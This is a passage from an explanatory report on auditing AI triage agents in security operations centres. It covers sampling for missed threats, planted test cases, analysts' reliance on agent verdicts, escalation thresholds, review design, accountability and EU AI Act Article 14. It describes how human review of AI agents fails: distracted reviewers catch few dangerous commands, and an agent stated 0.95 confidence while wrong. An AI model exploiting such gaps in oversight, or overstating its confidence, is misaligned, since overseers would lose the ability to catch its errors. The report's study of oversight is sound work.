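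InfoGuard also checks more closely when errors become frequent and less closely when quality stays high. Bortoluzzi describes this as calibrating trust by rule, but the rule must be applied carefully when misses are rare. Even an agent that misses one threat in five would pass five samples of 100 in a row 36% of the time. The total number of clean checks is a better reason to check less closely than the number of consecutive weeks without an error.

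The team should reset that total to zero when the agent changes. The redesign by Tsegai and colleagues greatly reduced misses, and a bad change could increase them. The team should also draw a fresh sample when there are new log sources or new kinds of alert. If engineers have used the errors in an old sample to improve the agent's instructions, its score on that sample will overstate its performance. The old cases are still useful for checking that a new version doesn't repeat known mistakes.

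### Planting cases with known answers

Random samples contain few threats, so some teams plant their own. A SOC could stage an attack on a test machine or replay a past one. If the agent and analysts together catch 80 of 100 planted threats, the team can estimate their recall at about 71% to 87% without reading thousands of harmless alerts. The team can also test the analysts alone by attaching a wrong verdict to a case, as Bono did in Microsoft's trial.

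*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail how staff at a Houston laboratory passed invented cases through the normal workflow over several years. They made up names and addresses, bought blood with known alcohol levels and delivered the evidence to the police property room. By 2018, they were aiming for test cases to equal 5% of each section's completed work.

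Between 2015 and 2018, analysts completed 861 of these test cases and recognised 51 (6%) as tests. Some stood out because their forms had unusually neat handwriting or consecutive case numbers. The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for spotting a test and used their explanations of how they spotted it to make later cases more convincing. In a SOC, a machine with no ordinary activity before the planted attack could reveal the test.

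Analysts completed all 861 cases satisfactorily, so by the 3/*n* rule their failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 290. But the known answers were sometimes wrong. In one case, staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff.

Unrealistic test cases can also make people seem better at spotting problems than they are. At many airports, software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners notice. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the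 airport studied caught 88% of the added threats, but some threats may have been easier to notice because they looked wrong.

Planted cases can change how people search, even when they look real. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare letter T among Ls. Students found more of the ordinary targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained a T and gave feedback. When there were two kinds of target, students improved more on the kind that appeared more often in the extra trials. A SOC that plants mostly phishing cases may therefore make its analysts better at catching phishing but learn little about how they handle stolen passwords.

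### Tracing incidents back to closed alerts

After a real incident, investigators can check whether the agent or an analyst closed an earlier alert about the same attack. They already have to reconstruct what happened, so this adds little work and can show exactly how the miss occurred. The team can't calculate an error rate this way, because undiscovered attacks aren't counted.

Breast screening programmes do a similar review of cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next appointment. *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* covers 476 of these cancers, with a median of 722 days between screening and diagnosis. A SOC that waited that long might no longer have the logs and would probably have changed its agent several times.

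Reviewers looking back could see the cancer on 59% of the earlier mammograms, but classified only 5% of the 476 as suspicious. The number of misses therefore depends heavily on whether a miss means any cancer visible in hindsight or only one that should have worried a careful reader at the time.

Knowing the outcome also biases the reviewer. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew that a cancer had followed were more likely to call the earlier mammogram positive than reviewers who saw it during routine work. A SOC can reduce this bias by mixing the original alert with other closed alerts. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, the reviewers knew that every case was a cancer but looked at the screening image before the later diagnostic one.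 An investigator could likewise read the original alert before learning how the attack unfolded.

### Do analysts follow the right verdicts?

To see whether the agent's verdict helps an analyst, a team has to know what the analyst thought before seeing it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer, show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. They leave out cases where the first answer matches the advice, since these can't show whom the person relied on. They then calculate two shares:

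- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, how often the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, how often the person kept the right answer.

Here is an invented set of 40 alerts judged by one analyst.

| Analyst's first answer | Agent's verdict | Alerts | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
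|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All | | 40 | 32 | 8 |

This analyst's relative AI reliance is 80% (8 of 10), and their relative self-reliance is 40% (2 of 5). They usually accept good advice, but when the agent disagrees with a right answer, they give it up more often than they keep it. Other common measures don't show this. The agreement rate is 90%, and the switch fraction is 73% (11 of 15). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The analyst's accuracy rose from 27 right answers to 32, but copying the agent would have given the same score.

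Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. The AI was right on half of the reviews chosen for the study. People who saw only the AI's answer switched to correct advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, people switched to correct advice 39% of the time and resisted wrong advice 69% of the time. The increase in switching was only just statistically significant, and the drop in resistance could easily be due to chance. By the same measure, doctors in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues resisted wrong advice 65% of the time (31 of 48).

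Combining the share of correct advice people accept with the share of wrong advice they override can hide a weakness in one of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, so the explanations didn't measurably help them reject it.

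A SOC would need many more cases than the invented example has. Two out of five is compatible with a true self-reliance anywhere from 5% to 85%, and estimating it to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 cases in which the analyst was right at first and the agent was wrong. An accurate agent makes few such errors, so the SOC would have to seed most of them. Answering before seeing the agent's verdict may also make analysts more resistant to bad advice than they are in ordinary work, where they see the verdict from the start.

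### What misplaced reliance costs

An analyst can lose accuracy by following the agent too often, or by following it on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. With one point for each right answer, the 40 alerts work out as follows:

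1. Always following the agent scores 32, and always ignoring it scores 27. The better of these, 32, is the baseline.
2. If the evidence is good enough to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker follows the agent on the 10 alerts where only it was right and scores 37.
3. The analyst followed the agent in 11 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it 11 times would accept one wrong verdict and score 36.
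4. The analyst scored 32.

The analyst therefore lost one point by following the agent too often (reliance loss) and four by choosing the wrong cases (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the five points between the baseline and the ideal score, which gives 20% and 80%. Persuading this analyst to trust the agent slightly less would recover at most one point. They would gain more from evidence that helped them recognise wrong verdicts. Real evidence often leaves some doubt, so 37 is an upper limit.

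Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law school admission questions. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

The result also depends on how heavily a miss is weighted. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) weights a missed attack 10 times as heavily as a false alarm in its simulation. Suppose the agent's five errors in the disagreements were misses and the analyst's 10 were false alarms. The analyst's final decisions would then include three misses and two false alarms, for a penalty of 32 points. Ignoring the agent would have led to 10 false alarms, for a penalty of 10 points. The 10-to-one ratio is an assumption, and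 a SOC would have to choose its own, but the same decisions that raised the analyst's accuracy could have left the organisation worse off.

### When the right answer is a judgement call

All of these measurements need a reference answer, and experts don't always agree on one. At the university SOC, the agent and the analysts disagreed about whether an attack that the firewall had blocked still counted as malicious. In Houston, a second firearms examiner who couldn't see the first one's conclusions reached a different conclusion in 8 of 40 cases. The examiners settled all eight by discussion.

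A SOC can have two reviewers record their answers separately before they talk. If they still disagree afterward, a third reviewer can decide. A narrower question also helps. Reviewers can answer "Did the logs available at the time justify further investigation?" more easily than "Was this an attack?", and they won't blame the agent for missing facts that nobody could have known. Some cases will remain unsettled, and the team should report them separately instead of counting them as benign. If reviewers can't agree about one in 20 closed alerts, an audit can't show that the agent is wrong on fewer than one in 1,000.

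## Which verdicts should people review, and how should the review be arranged?

SOCs disagree about whether analysts should review an agent's benign verdicts. Bono would let Microsoft's agent close those cases, on the grounds that analysts mostly agree with it. Most of the security staff whom Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* want a person to check the output before it takes effect. Swimlane and Elastic would let an agent close some cases alone once its measured accuracy on them is high enough.

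| Position | Cost of a miss | Agent's recall | Value of a distracted reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reviewing benign verdicts | Moderate | High, so few threats remain among the closed cases | Close to nothing |
| Keep a person on every consequential decision | Very high | Unknown or doubtful | Still enough to justify the time |
| Grant autonomy by alert type | Differs between types | Measurable for each type | Worth paying for where misses are common |

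### What a review is worth

Reviewing a benign verdict prevents a miss only if the verdict is wrong and the reviewer notices. In the earlier example queue, the agent missed 20 of 100 threats, and one benign verdict in 486 was wrong. If reviewers recognised 54% of the misses, as analysts who saw the agent's verdict did in Microsoft's trial, they would have to read an average of 900 benign verdicts to recover one threat.

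The next table shows how long that takes at two speeds. Analysts in Microsoft's trial spent about 1.8 minutes on each cleared email, and participants in the Cloud Security Alliance's study spent 30 minutes on a login alert with an agent's help.

| Benign verdicts reviewed | Share that are wrong | Reviews per threat recovered | Hours per threat at 1.8 minutes each | Hours per threat at 30 minutes each |
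|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual alerts only | 1 in 25 | 46 | 1.4 | 23 |
| All alerts | 1 in 486 | 900 | 27 | 450 |
| Familiar alerts only | 1 in 4,600 | 8,500 | 256 | 4,260 |

Reviewing only the 449 benign verdicts on unusual alerts would find about 10 of the 20 missed threats, while reviewing all 9,722 benign verdicts would find about 11.

Whether this review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed threat does. If the average miss does as much harm as losing 300 hours of an analyst's time, the team should review every cleared email but only the unusual login alerts. With an agent that catches 99% of threats, finding one missed threat would take about 540 hours even at the faster speed, so Bono would be right to stop reviewing everything. A SOC that expects a miss to do as much harm as losing thousands of hours would still want to review everything.

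The reviewer's attention matters too. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. Reviewers who caught misses at that rate would need about 3,600 reviews, four times as many, to recover one threat. The case for keeping a person on every decision therefore depends on the reviewer still paying attention after hundreds of uneventful cases.

### What SOC staff delegate and what they keep

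Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red-teamers, who test an organisation's defences by attacking them. All had used language models. Participants listed possible uses, ranked them by impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow. They then rated five risks that the researchers had chosen.

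They were most comfortable delegating work with text, such as writing incident reports and summarising news of new threats. Many also used a model to make sense of unfamiliar systems. One red-teamer who didn't know the log format of a Cisco wireless controller gave the model the device's manual and then one of its logs.

A majority of participants rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one said. Others objected that a model lacks information about the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. About half the participants blamed such errors on missing context, and some said their own SOC couldn't supply it.

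That objection should weaken as more SOCs connect agents to their records, as Elastic has. The interviews focused on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, and the earliest took place nearly two years ago, so these views may understate what current agents can do. The worry about human behaviour is less likely to go out of date.

Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let an attack through. SOC staff have traditionally complained about false alarms, and one security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The rating is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers put over-reliance on the list and defined it as "excessive dependence". But participants had raised concerns of their own before seeing the list, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output.

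One manager described how people could get into the habit of skipping reviews. They use a model in daily life and it works, so they start using it at work. At some point they skip a review because that is easier, and then they skip the next. Other participants blamed inexperience, time pressure and exhaustion, or wrong explanations that sound coherent. Some thought analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI.

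A majority wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. Such an agent would miss fewer attacks but send analysts more false alarms, which many SOCs bought an agent to reduce.

Participants proposed more safeguards than they used. Nearly all suggested having the model look up the organisation's own documents before answering, but only one reported doing so. Several wanted a second model to check the first, although Tsegai and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of their challenger agent from chance. Many asked for reasons and sources, but two warned that citations can be unreliable and that a model can give a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Written policies also had limits, as employees at one company forwarded data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

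The safeguard participants did use was review by experienced colleagues. Such review is hard to scale. Some participants thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while junior staff benefit most from its help.

These are opinions from volunteers, mostly in Western Europe, and the researchers didn't test whether any safeguard works. The interviews do show that wanting human review doesn't stop people from adopting language models. Many participants planned to use them despite their doubts because they felt that competitors and attackers left them little choice.

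### Letting the agent close some kinds of alert

One company in the interviews, with more than 150,000 employees, already grants AI autonomy by alert type. Its security chief reported using a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The study doesn't give the system's error rate.

Automation is safer for this alert because it fires often enough for a team to measure the agent's mistakes, and because the usual response is easy to undo. One analyst argued that locking an account by mistake is "not a big deal", since an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another considered any automated action too risky. Isolating a critical server by mistake would do more damage than locking one account.

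When an agent wrongly locks an account, the owner complains, but nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, and the attacker stays in the network. Yet a workflow like Microsoft's resolve-benign sends malicious verdicts to people and closes alerts judged benign without human review. A SOC that wants people to review every consequential decision should include decisions to close alerts.

If a team requires measured accuracy before it stops reviewing an alert type, people will keep reviewing rare alerts. A type that fires 500 times a year would take six years to supply 3,000 clean checks, even if the team re-read every closure. In the example queue, the unusual alerts that people would still review contain 18 of the 20 misses. The team has to count missed threats separately from overall agreement.

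A familiar kind of alert can still hide a new attack. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the breach of the phone-software company 3CX to argue that agents should pass practical tests before they close alerts. In 2023, attackers put malware into a genuine update of 3CX's program, and some customers dismissed the resulting warnings as false alarms. An agent with a long record of correctly clearing alerts about trusted software could make the same mistake. A team that lets an agent close such alerts on its own therefore still has to review a sample of the ones it closes.

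### Deciding before seeing the verdict

For the cases that people do review, a SOC can make them think before they see the agent's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals. Some participants answered first and could then revise their choice. Others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or click to request it. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

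A later study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), found a drawback to recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Among 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help, those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also took no longer, which suggests that the extra step can add little time when the evidence is a single image.

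In a SOC, the time needed for review depends on how long an analyst takes to investigate without the agent. Unaided analysts in Microsoft's trial recognised 83% of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared. At that rate, reviewers would find one missed threat for every 586 benign verdicts they checked in the example queue.

| | Reviewer sees the verdict first | Reviewer decides first |
|---|---|---|
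| Reviews per threat recovered | 900 | 586 |
| Harmless cases wrongly flagged per threat recovered | About 126 | About 205 |
| Hours per threat, emails | 27 | 22 |
| Hours per threat, login alerts | 450 | 760 |

Having analysts decide before they see the agent's verdict looks worthwhile for emails, which take about two minutes to read with or without the agent. It looks much slower for login alerts, which took 78 minutes by hand and 30 with the agent. This comparison assumes that analysts spot the agent's misses as often in login alerts as in emails, which nobody has tested. A SOC could save some of that time by letting the agent collect the logs but hiding its verdict and reasoning, although the analyst still wouldn't see logs that the agent failed to collect.

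The dermatology doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues answered before seeing the AI's answer, but when the AI wrongly disagreed with a right answer, they kept their own only 65% of the time. If analysts did the same, the share who recognise a missed threat would fall from 83% to 54%, which is also the share who caught it when they saw the verdict from the start. The two groups and tasks were very different, so the match is a coincidence. Still, the doctors' changed answers are a good reason to send disagreements to a second person instead of asking the first to reconsider.

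### Showing confidence

A confidence score can help an analyst only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts marked "90% confident" are right. Even then, the analyst needs to know how much confidence is enough to close an alert.

Chowdhury and Tanvir calculate this from the costs of the two mistakes, by the same reasoning that gave the 20% threshold in Microsoft's trial. If *p* is the chance that an alert is a real attack, the threshold for escalating it is

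*p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for review is a 1/11, or about 9.1%, chance that the alert is malicious. An alert that the agent is "90% confident" is benign should go to an analyst, because that leaves a 10% chance that it's malicious. If a miss is 100 times as bad, even "98% confident" isn't enough to skip review. Few people would guess this from a percentage on the screen, so the display should also state whether the alert is above the SOC's threshold.

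Chowdhury and Tanvir then simulated three displays, using two standard statistical classifiers and UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network records. They assumed that analysts would escalate at a threshold of 50% with no confidence score and 70% with an uncalibrated score. With a calibrated score and a recommendation, the simulated analysts escalated at a threshold of 9.1%.

The paper doesn't make the comparison in the last row of the table. The collection's standard test set has 45,332 attacks and 37,000 harmless records, so escalating everything would incur a penalty of 37,000 points.

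| Classifier | Escalation threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost (10 per miss, 1 per false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
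| Random forest | 9.1%, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |
| None | Escalate everything | 0 | 37,000 | 37,000 |

The lower threshold greatly reduced missed attacks, but with logistic regression it cost more than escalating every record. The random forest did better, although it still escalated nearly half of the harmless records. In a queue with 9,900 harmless alerts, it would raise about 4,800 false alarms. A classifier recalibrated for a queue with few attacks would raise fewer, but it would probably miss more attacks.

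The simulation also can't show how a display affects people, because its results follow from the thresholds the researchers assigned to each display. They added a safeguard that escalates uncertain alerts even below the threshold, but it never had any effect because they defined high uncertainty as a 45–55% chance of attack, far above the 9.1% threshold. They designed a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners to test the displays but left it for future work.

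The formula is still useful, since it follows from the costs alone, but a calibrated score is harder to get. To tell a 1% chance of attack from a 0.1% chance, a SOC would need the true outcomes of thousands of closed alerts. Until it has them, a percentage from a language model may give analysts a false sense of precision. In the published AIDA example, the Strategist was wrong with a stated confidence of 0.95.

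### Fewer decisions, and news of how they turned out

Asking people to make fewer decisions should leave them more time for each one. Claude Code users reject its plans far more often than its permission requests, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it. No study has tested whether security analysts catch more wrong verdicts when they have fewer verdicts to review.

One SOC analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a coworker writes each playbook, the set of steps for handling a type of incident, and that at least two people must approve it before anyone uses it. A SOC could require the same approval before an agent is allowed to close a type of alert. Two people would examine the agent's measured misses and a sample of its closures, then approve the authority for a fixed period.

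One wrong approval can now close hundreds of alerts, so the team can limit how many the agent may close before someone checks a sample. A standing approval can also stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply, as the exclusions in SigmaHQ often did. An expiry date addresses this.

Concentrating review on unusual alerts would also help reviewers catch errors. They would meet a wrong benign verdict about once in 25 cases instead of once in 486, and people generally find a larger share of targets when targets are more common.

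Analysts also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could tell a good assistant from a bad one only when they were told the right answers. The same feedback made them more likely to accept a good assistant's first mistake, so a monthly message that the agent was right 99.8% of the time could do harm. It would be more useful to tell analysts which threats the agent missed, what kinds of alert they were and what evidence would have exposed them.

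Finding those answers takes the most work, because the team has to re-read closed alerts or plant known cases. Someone then has to tell the analyst who accepted the verdict what the answer was. If managers use the results to punish people, analysts will have a reason to escalate everything. Houston's forensic laboratory instead gave its staff gift cards for spotting planted cases.

### Who answers for an accepted mistake?

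When an analyst accepts a wrong benign verdict, it is often unclear who is responsible. One security chief in the interviews asked whether responsibility would fall on the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor. The same interviewee said that customers whose files criminals had encrypted wouldn't care about the technology and would "want accountability."

TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a column by a technology executive at the security vendor Splunk, puts responsibility on named leaders, in most cases the chief information security officer. The column is an opinion rather than a legal analysis, but it places responsibility with the people who control analysts' working conditions. Managers decide how many alerts an analyst must clear in a shift and whether one click can close a case. It isn't fair to hold an analyst responsible for a log the agent never searched when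 the analyst had only five seconds to read the summary.

The analyst is still responsible for ignoring evidence they saw. To distinguish this from cases where the analyst never saw the evidence, a SOC needs a record of what the agent displayed, what the analyst opened and who authorised any automatic closure. Elastic's "Close Case: AI Correct" button records that an analyst agreed, which isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

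### What Article 14 requires

Under *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must make it possible for the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular case, and to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

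These powers may not change much by themselves. Analysts in Microsoft's trial could overrule any verdict, and Anthropic's testers could reject any command. The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on suppliers, because a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause automation bias. The employer controls much of that setting, including the length of the queue.

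Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum. The Act doesn't require a second person for other kinds of triage.

Most security triage agents probably fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists examples from its draft guidelines. One system the Commission considers not high-risk monitors an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, also reads the draft as excluding systems used solely for cybersecurity from the critical infrastructure category. An agent that also controlled physical equipment could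 be treated differently.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies software that sorts emergency calls by urgency as high-risk, even when the call-taker makes the final decision. Software like the cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen would probably qualify. So would a system that ranks patients in an emergency department.

Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include emergency calls and emergency patient triage. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices as an example of these products and advises companies not to expect another extension.

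Systems already on the market by those dates will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
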